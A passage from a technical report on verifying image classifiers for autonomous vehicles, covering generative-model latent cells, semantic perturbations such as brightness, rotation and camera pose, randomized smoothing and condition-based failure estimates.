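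Parameshwaran and Wang rely on a similar condition when they verify steering through a VAE. They assume that the controller's output on a reconstruction is within ε of its output on the original picture, and they aim for an ε of about one hundredth of the output. A proof that steering stays between 0.1 and 0.4 would then imply a range of about 0.099 to 0.404 for camera pictures.

Suppose the verifier proves that a sign classifier has a margin of at least m throughout a cell. A camera picture whose reconstruction lies in the cell gets the cell's label if its margin is less than m below the reconstruction's. The assessor can use unlabelled pictures to estimate how often this condition holds. It may hold often even where the pixel distance is far too large for the first argument.

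Checking the third condition, by confirming the cells' required labels to within 1 in 1,000, again takes about 3,000 labelled pictures. Those pictures could have tested the classifier directly, so the proof saves fewer labels than it first appears to. It is more useful for finding faults and for covering codes that fall between the collected pictures.

### Missing conditions, unclear labels and wrong frequencies

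A generator cannot learn conditions that its training data lack. If snow covers the sign in 1 of 1,000 operational pictures, a random training set of 2,000 has a 14% chance of containing no such picture. The generator may then rebuild a snowy sign as a clean one. Held-out pictures from the same collection probably lack snow too, so the measured d would not reveal this error.

A generator can fail to reproduce conditions that are in its training data. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained drew only the gaps between the dashes of the runway's centre line. This fault, called mode collapse, occurs when a GAN produces only a few kinds of picture that the second network misclassifies as real. Katz and colleagues noticed it by comparing real and generated pictures, and confirmed it with a recall plot.

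A VAE can estimate how uncertain each pixel is, but *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) shows that this estimate is unreliable where there were no training data, sometimes high and sometimes low. The paper replaces it with an estimate that rises with distance from the latent codes of the training data. Many public VAE programs fix the uncertainty at a constant, so it can't warn that a point is far from the training data.

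Some codes produce pictures with no clear label. Halfway between a code for "stop" and a code for "park", the generator may draw a blend of the two signs. The blend has no correct label, so proving that the classifier labels it "stop" doesn't show whether the classifier is right. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of problems with a similar formal check. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the two distances match over a range of requested distances and four other inputs that control the surroundings. An assessor could check sign labels in the same way, but the second network can share the generator's mistakes, so people still need to look at some of the pictures.

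Finally, codes that are common in the latent space may be rare in operation. Katz and colleagues sampled positions evenly from 11 metres left to 11 metres right of the centre line, and headings evenly within 30 degrees. Even sampling is sensible for training, but an aircraft that follows the centre line well spends little time 10 metres away from it. This is another reason to weight the cells by encoded operational pictures.

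### Distances that depend on the coordinates

The numbers in a latent code have no natural scale. Suppose a generator has a single input z, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We can define u = z² and build a second generator that takes the square root of u and passes it to the first. Both generators make the same pictures with the same frequencies. But the cell where u lies between 0 and 0.25 contains every z from 0 to 0.5, so a quarter of u's range holds half of the probability.

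This matters when the assessor samples evenly within a cell, but not when the assessor weights cells by counting operational pictures and proves each cell correct. Suppose the classifier fails whenever z is below 0.1. The true failure rate in the cell above is then 0.1/0.5 = 20%. The same failures have u below 0.01, so sampling evenly over u gives 0.01/0.25 = 4%. A radius around a code is equally arbitrary, because the same radius covers different pictures in u and in z.

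Arvanitidis and colleagues remove this dependence by measuring how much the picture changes. Let J be the Jacobian of the generator, the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. For a small step Δ in the code, the squared change in the picture is approximately

‖g(z + Δ) − g(z)‖² ≈ Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ.

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in pixel space back to the latent space. The length of a path is the sum of its small steps, measured with this metric. If the picture is a single pixel with brightness z, and u = z², then J is 1 in terms of z and 1/(2√u) in terms of u. The cell from z = 0 to z = 0.5 has length 0.5 in z, and integrating 1/(2√u) from u = 0 to u = 0.25 also gives 0.5.

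To test whether these lengths are more meaningful, Arvanitidis and colleagues grouped MNIST codes into clusters without using their labels. They used three digits at a time, and scored the clusters by the F-measure, which is 100% for a perfect match with the true digits:

| Digits | Ordinary latent distance | Pullback distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
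| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Their metric has a second term for the VAE's uncertainty, which lengthens paths through regions without data, so the gain depends partly on their improved uncertainty estimate. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (2021) notes that this approach becomes unstable when latent codes have many dimensions and is still slow for complex generators.

Ordinary latent distance may sometimes be good enough. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that VAEs trained on faces and house numbers had surprisingly little curvature, so straight lines between codes were close to the shortest paths. But even when the shortest paths are straight, equal latent distances can correspond to different amounts of change in the output. For example, with only one latent number, every path is straight, but the width of a cell still depends on whether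 it is measured in u or z.

The pullback metric also has the faults of pixel distance. A path along the generator's surface is at least as long as the direct L2 distance between its ends, so moving a white bar sideways by one pixel is still a longer path than many changes of digit. An assessor can use the metric to find and split cells where the picture changes a lot, but it doesn't measure how often inputs fall in those cells during operation or whether the pictures in a cell share a label.

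### Why code numbers rarely match named factors

In a disentangled code, separate numbers control properties such as brightness and viewing angle, so the assessor can describe each cell in words. Training on unlabelled pictures cannot guarantee that the code will be disentangled.

Suppose brightness z₁ and angle z₂ are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Then a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A generator that takes a and b can make the same pictures with the same frequencies, so the pictures alone give no reason to prefer one pair of variables over the other. A cell that keeps a close to zero contains both dark pictures of signs turned one way and bright pictures of signs turned the other.

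Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that any two or more independent factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways that leave the distribution unchanged while making every new number depend on every factor. An unsupervised method can therefore separate the factors only through assumptions about the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings appeared to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores for disentanglement do not always agree.

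A few labels help a great deal in selecting and training disentangled models. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four data sets with known factors. About 100 labelled pictures were enough to select well-disentangled models, and also using the labels in training worked even better. Selection still worked when each factor was labelled with only five levels, when a tenth of the labels were random, or when only two factors had labels. All four data sets show simple shapes or single objects under controlled variation, so street scenes may need more labels.

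Weaker information can also be enough for disentanglement, such as knowing which pairs of pictures share a factor or which of two pictures has more of it. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out when such information guarantees disentanglement and when it does not. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) trains a model with weak supervision on artificial pictures and transfers it to real microscope images that have no factor labels. It reports good disentanglement there, though microscope images vary in fewer ways than pictures of a street.

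Results on a real optical bench are less encouraging. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), the true factors were three light intensities and the angles of two polarising filters. A method that learns without labels from several views of the same scene had difficulty recovering the angles. The pictures did contain this information, since the same encoder explained 99.3% of the angles' variance when trained directly on labelled angles.

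A factor can also spread over several code numbers, as *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) points out, and matching numbers to factors by hand takes a lot of work. The paper's automatic alternative trains a predictor for each factor and checks which code numbers the predictor uses most, but this again requires labels.

An assessor who has labels can build them into the generator from the start. Akinwande and colleagues criticise GANs because a box of noise values doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. In their generator, every latent number is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, recorded when a simulator drew the training picture. This generator reproduced held-out simulator frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. On a colour version of the emergency braking problem that nobody had verified before, they settled more than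 80% of the states, by proof or by finding a failure.

### Comparing errors on real and generated pictures

The most direct check of a generator is to run the classifier on labelled camera pictures and on their reconstructions. Matching error rates are not enough, because the errors may fall on different pictures. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle's maker tests 1,000 pairs:

| | Reconstruction labelled correctly | Reconstruction mislabelled |
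|---|---|---|
| Camera picture labelled correctly | 965 | 15 |
| Camera picture mislabelled | 17 | 3 |

The classifier has similar error rates on camera pictures (2.0%) and the generator's reconstructions (1.8%), but the errors are mostly on different pictures. Of the 20 camera pictures it mislabels, it labels the reconstructions of 17 correctly. So even if all 982 correctly labelled reconstructions lie in proved cells, the classifier still fails on 1.7% of the corresponding camera pictures.

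Katz and colleagues made such a comparison in 2021. The network's errors in estimating position and heading had a similar spread on true and generated pictures, and simulated journeys from nine starting positions looked similar with both. But the true pictures came from a flight simulator, and the errors could have a similar spread even if the network made different errors on a true picture and its generated counterpart.

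More recent measurements resemble this check but compare other quantities. Akinwande and colleagues compare generated frames with held-out ones, and Parameshwaran and Wang treat agreement between outputs as an assumption with a target value. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) does test a certificate on real hardware. It verifies a network that rebuilds pictures from radio signals, then sends one picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes between two radios, 30 times each. The largest error for each class was between 38% and 65% of the certified bound. This is encouraging, but repeats of the same picture gave almost the same error, so the 300 transmissions amount to about ten independent tests. Ten random tests without a violation would show only that violations occur less than 26% of the time. The certificate also applies only while noise and phase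 stay within the ranges measured on the link.

Theory does not yet replace the measurement. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) bounds the difference between a classifier's error on real data and its training error on a mixture of real and generated pictures. The result it builds on applies only to a classifier trained on that mixture by a method whose output hardly changes when one training picture changes. The delivery vehicle's finished network is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

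### An acceptance procedure

An assessor can carry out four checks before using latent cells in a failure estimate.

1. Measure reconstruction on held-out pictures. These should come from other days and other streets than the training data. The assessor records the distance that covers 99.9% of pictures, separately for each main condition, and compares it with the radius that the verifier can prove. If the distance is larger, the proofs apply only to generated pictures, and the failure rate of the cell's real pictures has to come from labelled samples. The vehicle can also calculate this distance in operation and flag pictures that exceed it.

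2. Test rare conditions on purpose. For each condition in the operational design domain, such as snow, glare or graffiti, the assessor collects about 60 pictures and has people check whether the condition survives reconstruction. If it survives in all 60, the assessor can be 95% confident that the generator loses it in fewer than 5% of such pictures. Conditions that disappear belong in the remainder cell.

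3. Have people label the corners of cells. A box of 8 latent numbers has 256 corners, each 2.8 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, so the label is most likely to have changed there. The assessor decodes 100 corners from randomly chosen cells, adds some random interior codes, and lets people answer "unclear". If every corner has the required label, fewer than 3% of corners are likely to be wrong, at 95% confidence. Cells with unclear pictures need splitting or removal.

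4. Count the errors that reconstruction hides. The assessor runs the classifier on labelled operational pictures whose codes fall in proved cells, and counts how many it mislabels. With no errors in 300 pictures, the failure rate in the proved cells is below 1% at 95% confidence. The assessor should enter that 1% in the weighted sum, since a zero would require the full transfer argument.

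## Building cells from continuous factors such as lighting and pose

A conditional generator has to learn from data how a picture changes with the camera's position. For simpler changes, an assessor can write a formula. Brightening a picture adds the same number to every pixel value, and rotating it moves every pixel around the centre by the same angle. The cell is then a range of brightness changes or rotation angles, which has a clear meaning that a range of unlabelled latent codes usually lacks.

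Let g(x, k) be image x after it is changed by an amount k. The assessor chooses a range for k, such as −5 to 5 degrees. A program bounds each pixel of g(x, k) over that range, preferably as a function of k. A verifier then propagates these bounds through the classifier, as it does for a pixel ball.

### A brightness range for two pixels

Suppose a classifier reads pictures of two pixels, and its margin is 3x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.35. The picture (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.6. Changing the brightness by b adds b to both pixels, so the margin becomes

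0.6 + 3b − 2.5b = 0.6 + 0.5b.

If b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin stays between 0.5 and 0.7, which proves the cell.

The L-infinity ball of radius 0.2 contains all of these pictures, but it lets the two pixels change independently. Lowering x₁ by 0.2 and raising x₂ by 0.2 gives a margin of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5, so no verifier can prove that the margin stays positive throughout the ball.

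For any linear classifier with weights wᵢ, a brightness change of up to ε lowers the margin by at most ε|Σwᵢ|, whereas a pixel ball of radius ε can lower it by εΣ|wᵢ|. In a picture with thousands of pixels, positive and negative weights largely cancel in Σwᵢ but not in Σ|wᵢ|, so the pixel ball usually allows a much larger drop in the margin.

The formula must also account for pixel values that reach their limit. If x₁ started at 0.95 and the margin were again 0.6, brightening by 0.2 would raise x₁ by only 0.05 but x₂ by the full 0.2. The margin would fall to 0.25 instead of rising to 0.7.

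### Extra layers for brightness, colour and rotation

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, turn such formulas into extra layers in front of the classifier. Their tool, Semantify-NN, gives an ordinary verifier a network whose input is the amount of change. For a brightness change b and a contrast change c, each pixel x becomes

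ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1),

where ReLU(v) is the larger of v and 0. This equals (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, also fits exactly into ReLU layers, because the red, green and blue values rise and fall in straight lines as the hue goes round the wheel.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared these layers with a method that gives the verifier a separate range for each pixel. The table shows the average change they could prove safe for a small network trained on German traffic signs. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

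| Factor | Separate pixel ranges | Extra layers | Extra layers, range split into parts | Smallest failure found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | 0.020 | 0.38 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With splitting, the proofs cover changes almost as large as the smallest ones that made the network fail. But each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong label. Estimating a failure rate requires the range over which no wrong label outscores the correct one, which may be smaller.

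Rotation is much harder. As a picture turns, each input pixel affects a given output pixel only over a narrow range of angles, and straight lines approximate that effect badly. Without splitting the range of angles, Semantify-NN could prove the traffic-sign network robust only to rotations averaging 0.04 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results on digits and CIFAR-10 could require splitting the range into about 40,000 parts.

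They reduced this computation by calculating the range of every unit for each part, merging these ranges, and using one set of linear bounds for all the parts. With 100 parts in every half degree, the proofs for the traffic-sign network reached 31.5 degrees on average, and the smallest angle with a failure was 33.4 degrees.

Some splitting is unavoidable. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a single pass of such a verifier proves that every picture in a set gets the same label, it also proves that label for every weighted average of them. Averaging a vertical bar with the same bar turned by 90 degrees gives a grey cross. If the classifier rightly gives the cross a different label, a single pass cannot prove the bar's label for the whole range from 0 to 90 degrees, even if the classifier labels every turned bar correctly.

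### Linear bounds on a turned picture

DeepG, a method from 2019, treats rotating an image as one function instead of bounding each sine and product separately. The function finds a pixel's new value by rotating the pixel's position back by the same angle. This position usually lies between four original pixels, and the new value is their average, weighted by closeness.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG bounds this value from below.

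1. It calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits a straight line that lies below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible on average.
2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant, which here limits how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It checks the gap at the midpoints of many small intervals and lowers the line enough to allow for the angles in between.

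Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree, and a 1-degree range is cut into 40 equal intervals. Every angle is within 1/80 of a degree of a midpoint, so the gap is at most 0.0025 smaller than at the nearest midpoint. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is −0.001, lowering the line by 0.0035 puts it at or below the pixel's value at every angle. The upper line is raised in the same way. Because the bounds for all pixels depend on the same angle, changes in different pixels can still cancel, as in the brightness example.

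Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replaced DeepG's searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way split into 1-degree cells, both versions proved 98 of 100 digits robust, and the time per digit fell from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both proved 65 of 100 pictures robust, and the time fell from 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, since the original DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

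Narrow cells mattered more than elaborate bounds. With 6-degree cells, the new version, Super-DeepG, proved robustness for only 86 digits. A method from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), which builds each bound from several straight pieces, did so for 91 at that width but took 28 seconds per digit. On a larger network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees for 18 of 100 pictures.

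### From proved pictures to a failure rate

These formulas change an existing picture, so a proof about one photograph of a stop sign covers only that photograph, at every angle in the range. An assessor who wants a failure rate for all stop signs therefore needs a random sample of correctly labeled photographs.

Suppose the 100 MNIST digits are a random sample of the upright digits a system receives, and each digit arrives rotated by up to 30 degrees. The classifier can fail only on digits without a proof, so the estimated failure rate is at most 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 6.2%. Both figures hold for any distribution of angles within that range.

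The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives an estimate of at most 35%. The classifier mislabelled 26 of the 100 pictures before rotation. For the other 9 counted in the 35%, either the classifier fails at some angle or it is correct at every angle but this has not been proved. Sampling angles would help distinguish these cases.

The assessor also has to convert changes into absolute values. A range of −0.2 to 0.2 around a dark photograph overlaps with the same range around a lighter one, so the two ranges do not form separate cells. If a cell covers an average brightness of 0.3 to 0.5, the brightness of a photograph with an average of 0.45 can change by −0.15 to 0.05. The assessor can then estimate the cell's probability from the average brightness of operational pictures, which is easy to measure.

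### Moving the camera

Turning a picture in its own plane corresponds to tilting the camera sideways. When a camera turns left or moves along the road, the perspective changes too. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify such changes for flat objects like traffic signs and road markings. A homography is the rule that maps one view of a flat surface to another. It moves a point (u₀, v₀) to a new horizontal position

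u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃),

with a similar formula for the vertical position. Dividing by the bottom line makes distant parts of the sign smaller. Durand and colleagues calculate the nine numbers hᵢⱼ from the camera's position and orientation, then bound each pixel with lines in the same way as DeepG.

They tested networks from the verification competition on 100 pictures from each data set:

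| Camera rotation | MNIST proved | CIFAR-10 proved | Traffic signs proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways tilt (roll), 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Up or down (pitch), 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Left or right (yaw), 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Verification also produced no proofs for traffic signs when the camera moved by up to a metre. Durand and colleagues think this suggests that the networks are brittle, and earlier work had found them vulnerable to small pixel changes.

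Despite the zeros, the networks may read some of the signs correctly. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign checks. Its bounds also enclose pictures that no camera position produces, so some counterexamples may not be real views. An assessor can check a counterexample by generating the view at its angle and running the classifier on it. Each 5-degree range was also a single cell, and narrower ranges may be easier to verify. On MNIST, the verifier verified 76% of pictures for yaw of up to 1 degree and none for yaw of up to 10 degrees.

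Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier, not trained for robustness, that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could prove robustness to camera movements of 10 centimetres for only 16% of pictures, and to rotations of 1 degree for only 1%. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds, so it would move beyond the distance covered by the proofs before the next video frame.

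Turning a camera also brings new parts of the scene into view, and a formula that starts from one picture has no pixels for them. Durand and colleagues usually filled the gap with black. On CIFAR-10, for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, they proved robustness for 34% of pictures with black filling and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels. An assessor could avoid the problem by starting from a wider photograph and cropping it after the change.

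Their formula holds for any scene if the camera only rotates about its centre. If the camera moves, the formula is exact only for a flat surface that nothing blocks. In a scene with depth, near objects shift against far ones and can hide them. MetaRoom, a set of competition problems about recognising indoor objects, handles depth with a dense three-dimensional scan of the room. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres of movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation either way as examples of its ranges. Covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000 such cells. The networks have only four or six layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* kept these problems, and the verifiers still receive a separate range for each pixel, so changes in different pixels cannot cancel each other out.

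Sampling avoids the need to divide factors into a grid of cells. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) shifts a robot's camera by random amounts of up to 1 millimetre along each of three axes and 1 degree around each. It records the largest change in the robot's movements and uses conformal inference to bound that change for new camera offsets. The number of factors hardly affects the amount of computation, but the bound assumes that offsets are uniformly distributed, which would be false for a mount that always sags the same way.

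To estimate how often pictures fall in each pose cell, the assessor also has to know the camera's pose in operation. Ordinary pose estimates will put some pictures near a boundary in the wrong cell. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) estimates the pose from an image with formal guarantees across all six dimensions of position and orientation.

### Smoothing over a factor

Randomized smoothing also works on continuous factors. *TSS* (2020) randomly transforms the whole image, for example by blurring or brightening it, instead of adding noise to every pixel. Its certificate covers a set of these transformations.

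The calculation for brightness is the same as for pixel noise, but in one dimension. If the random change in brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 99% of the copies get the same label, that label is certified for brightness changes of up to 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.47 in either direction. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a brightness change of 0.47 has an L2 length of about 180, while the pixel certificate for ImageNet had a radius of 0.5. However, the brightness certificate covers only changes along one line through pixel space.

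This calculation works only if two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 equals brightening by 0.3, unless some pixels reach white in between. Rotating a picture twice blurs it twice, so the result differs from a single larger rotation. *TSS* therefore has one version for changes that combine like brightening and another for changes like rotation. GSmooth, a later method, covers changes without a simple formula by training a network to imitate them, so its certificate depends on how accurately the network does so. Like the pixel version, all these certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier.

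### Learning pictures from distance and heading

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, train a decoder to draw a lane marker from two measured quantities, the vehicle's distance from the marker and its heading. A second network takes the drawn image and estimates the distance. The verifier has to prove that this estimate is within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the decoder.

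They divided the ranges of distance and heading into 400 cells. In another experiment they added a latent number for the width of a break in the painted line and used 242 cells:

| Result | Distance and heading | With a break in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Unknown | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The second experiment allowed errors of up to 0.5 metres and still had a lower share of proofs, though it used a different network and different ranges.

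If the vehicle visited the 400 cells equally often in operation, the proofs alone would show only that the failure rate is at most 45.5%, the share of cells without a proof. To get a better figure, the assessor has to sample the other 182 cells. The counterexamples are more immediately useful because each one is a distance and a heading, so a tester can put the vehicle in that position and see whether the network fails there.

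Checking the 400 cells took 208 hours, even though the images were only 16 by 16 pixels and the network had one hidden layer of 64 units. Current tools are faster. The other weakness is the decoder, which was trained on simulator images reduced to black and white. Its images scored 0.823 for similarity to the simulator's, where 1 is a perfect match. Serrano and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only relative to the decoder. The decoder can produce inaccurate images even though its inputs are a distance in metres and a heading in degrees, so it needs the same checks against real photographs as any other generator.

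### Directions set by text prompts

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses words to define changes that are easy to describe but have no simple formula, such as snow on a sign. The paper studies CLIP-type networks, which turn pictures and texts into unit-length vectors called embeddings. Such a network classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's.

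An assessor might write two prompts, "a photo of a sign" and "a photo of a snowy sign". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part in this plane and a part at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part by an angle φ towards the snowy prompt and leaves the second part alone. The margin between two labels becomes

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the picture, the two prompts and the two labels. Solving for the angles at which this is zero gives the exact points where one label overtakes the other, so the method needs neither linear bounds nor splitting.

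Suppose A is 0.03, B is −0.04 and C is 0, and the picture starts at φ = 0. The margin is then 0.05 cos(φ + 53.1°), and the label stays the same until φ reaches 36.9°.

The certificate relies on similarity to the word "snowy" as a measure of how snowy the picture is. Yang and colleagues allow for some error with a misalignment budget δ, a limit on the distance between the embeddings of a matching picture and text. This error changes the margin by at most δ times the distance between the two label embeddings. If that distance is 0.5 and δ is 0.04, the margin has to stay above 0.02, which reduces the certified range from 36.9 to 13.3 degrees. If δ is 0.06, nothing can be certified, even at the start.

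Yang and colleagues tried a range of budgets instead of measuring the real misalignment, which would have required more annotation. For random embeddings within each budget, the label almost always stayed the same wherever the certificate applied. This result supports the algebra but not the assumption about snow.

A realistic budget may be too large to certify anything. The margin cannot exceed the distance between the two label embeddings, so a budget of 1 or more rules out every proof. In CLIP, a picture and a matching caption typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so their embeddings are about 1.2 apart.

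Yang and colleagues also compared the prompt directions with series of gradually changing pictures. They fitted a curve through the pictures' embeddings and measured the share of the curve on which the label stayed the same. For changes of viewpoint in real pictures, this share differed from the share along the prompt direction by an average of 8.2 percentage points for cars, 14.1 for human actions and 26.8 for aircraft. Straight lines between two pictures did worse, with differences of 30 to 32 points. But CLIP had ordered the real pictures by their similarity to the prompt, so the comparison is not independent of the assumption it tests.

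Each certificate also covers only one curve for one picture, and some points on the curve may not be the embedding of any possible photograph. An assessor could use the method to find conditions worth testing in a CLIP-based classifier, but this evidence is too weak to justify recording a zero failure rate for snow.

### Named attributes and latent distance

A concept-bottleneck classifier first estimates named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then chooses a label from them. This appears to make its behaviour easier to certify when those attributes change. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such classifiers with ordinary ones on two kinds of generated change. They either moved the latent code by a limited distance or switched some named attributes on or off before the generator produced the image.

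They certified both with randomized smoothing. For latent codes, the certificate is an L2 radius, as in pixel space. For attributes, they switched each one with a fixed probability, and the certificate is the number of switches that cannot change the smoothed label. A latent radius has no fixed equivalent in attribute switches.

On pictures of 200 bird species, the concept-bottleneck classifier changed its label more often than the ordinary one under both kinds of change, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference with five switched attributes was statistically significant. The concept-bottleneck classifier's certificates were no better overall. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes, it was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the latent code but less robust to changes in the attributes. On an easier data set with ten classes,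 both classifiers were almost perfectly stable.

More attributes did not consistently help. With 27 attributes on the ten-class data, the largest switches changed 9.29% of the concept-bottleneck classifier's labels and 9.42% of the ordinary classifier's. With 36 attributes, they changed 3.11% and 2.65%.

These results concern stability, not correctness. Zhang and colleagues used only generated pictures on which both classifiers agreed, and took the shared label as the reference, so a mistake both made counted as correct. Switching attributes can also change the correct label. If two species differ mainly in the colour of the breast, a classifier should change its label when the breast changes colour. An assessor using such a certificate has to check that the generator changes only the named attribute, and that the bird is still the same species.

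### Shadows, occlusion and the camera's own effects

A shadow can darken only part of a picture, so a brightness formula that changes the whole picture at once doesn't capture it. In the two-pixel example, darkening both pixels by 0.25 leaves a margin of 0.475, but a shadow that darkens only the first pixel by 0.25 lowers the margin to −0.15, and the classifier fails. Describing a straight-edged shadow takes at least three more numbers, for its position, direction and darkness.

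Mohapatra and colleagues included a simple form of occlusion, a square patch of one colour tested in every position. Their traffic-sign network tolerated patches about 2.7 pixels wide on average. Leaves and stickers have other shapes, and a test with a single-colour patch is weak evidence of how the network would handle them.

Real cameras add noise, adjust their exposure and process the colours. An assessor can allow for noise by adding a small range for each pixel. If each pixel in the brightness example can also vary by 0.05, the lowest margin falls from 0.5 to 0.225, which is still enough for a proof. In a large network, these extra ranges add as much difficulty to the proof as they did for latent cells.

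To check a formula, the assessor can fix a camera in front of a sign and photograph it as the light changes. A program then adjusts the brightness and contrast of the first photograph to match each later one as closely as possible. The assessor compares the classifier's margins on each later photograph and its calculated version, as with a generator's reconstructions. The same test works for a simulator or a learned decoder, using photographs taken from measured positions.

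### Several factors at once

Proving that a classifier withstands each of two factors separately does not prove that it withstands both together. If its margin is 0.6, and darkness and rotation can each lower it by 0.4, the classifier passes both tests but may fail on a dark, rotated picture. The assessor therefore has to build a cell for each combination of ranges, so the number of ranges for one factor is multiplied by the number for the other. Super-DeepG needed 100 cells per digit to cover shifts of one pixel in two directions.

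Six numbers describe a camera's pose. Dividing each into 20 ranges gives 64 million cells per picture. At the speed Super-DeepG reached for rotated digits, about 0.0067 seconds per cell, checking one picture would take almost five days. The assessor can skip combinations that never occur in operation. For the rest, sampling combinations from operational records is more practical than checking every cell, because the computation required does not grow with the number of factors.

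### Ranges that change the correct label

A wide proved range is a good result only if the correct label stays the same throughout it. Shifting the hue by 120 degrees can turn a red traffic light green. The traffic-sign network kept its label over 139 degrees of hue on average, at least against one wrong alternative. In a traffic-light classifier, that would be a dangerous fault. Rotation has similar limits, because an arrow pointing ahead points right after a 90-degree turn. A sign in near darkness, or seen almost edge-on, may have no readable label.

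The assessor should have people label pictures from points along each range, as for the corners of latent cells, and put a boundary where the labels change. Pictures that people cannot label go into a separate cell, and the safety case has to specify how the vehicle should respond to them.

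## Building cells from discrete operating conditions

No simple formula or range of brightness or contrast covers all the effects of rain, which leaves drops on the lens, dims the sign and makes the road reflect headlights. An assessor can instead define a cell by the condition itself, as every picture the camera takes in the rain. Such a cell includes all of these effects as they occur on a real camera, and anyone can understand what it covers. But the assessor can only measure its failure rate, not prove it as they sometimes can for a range of brightness or angle.

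The work has five steps.

1. List the conditions that could affect the classifier, such as weather and time of day, and divide each into a few values.
2. Form the combinations, such as "rain, night", and remove those that cannot occur.
3. Estimate how often each combination occurs in operation.
4. Collect labelled pictures for each combination, from the road or from a simulator.
5. Estimate each cell's failure rate, with its uncertainty, and add up the weighted rates.

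### Listing the conditions

The list comes from the operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) splits an ODD into a taxonomy, which gives the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect each other, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Experts usually write the ODD early in development, and Christensen and colleagues say it is often incomplete for complex systems.

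One way to find missing conditions is to work backwards from accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. It starts from the danger of hitting a pedestrian and uses a fault tree to trace the causes. Detecting the pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, and braking depends on the road surface.

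They then give most of these conditions numerical limits. Rain is moderate from 0.25 centimetres per hour and heavy from 0.77, and the worst fog class has visibility below 60 metres. Their table has two levels of vehicle lighting, five of surrounding light, three each of rain, snow and speed, and five of fog, which makes 1,350 combinations. In the table, 60 km/h falls in both the medium and high speed ranges, so a car at exactly that speed would be in two cells.

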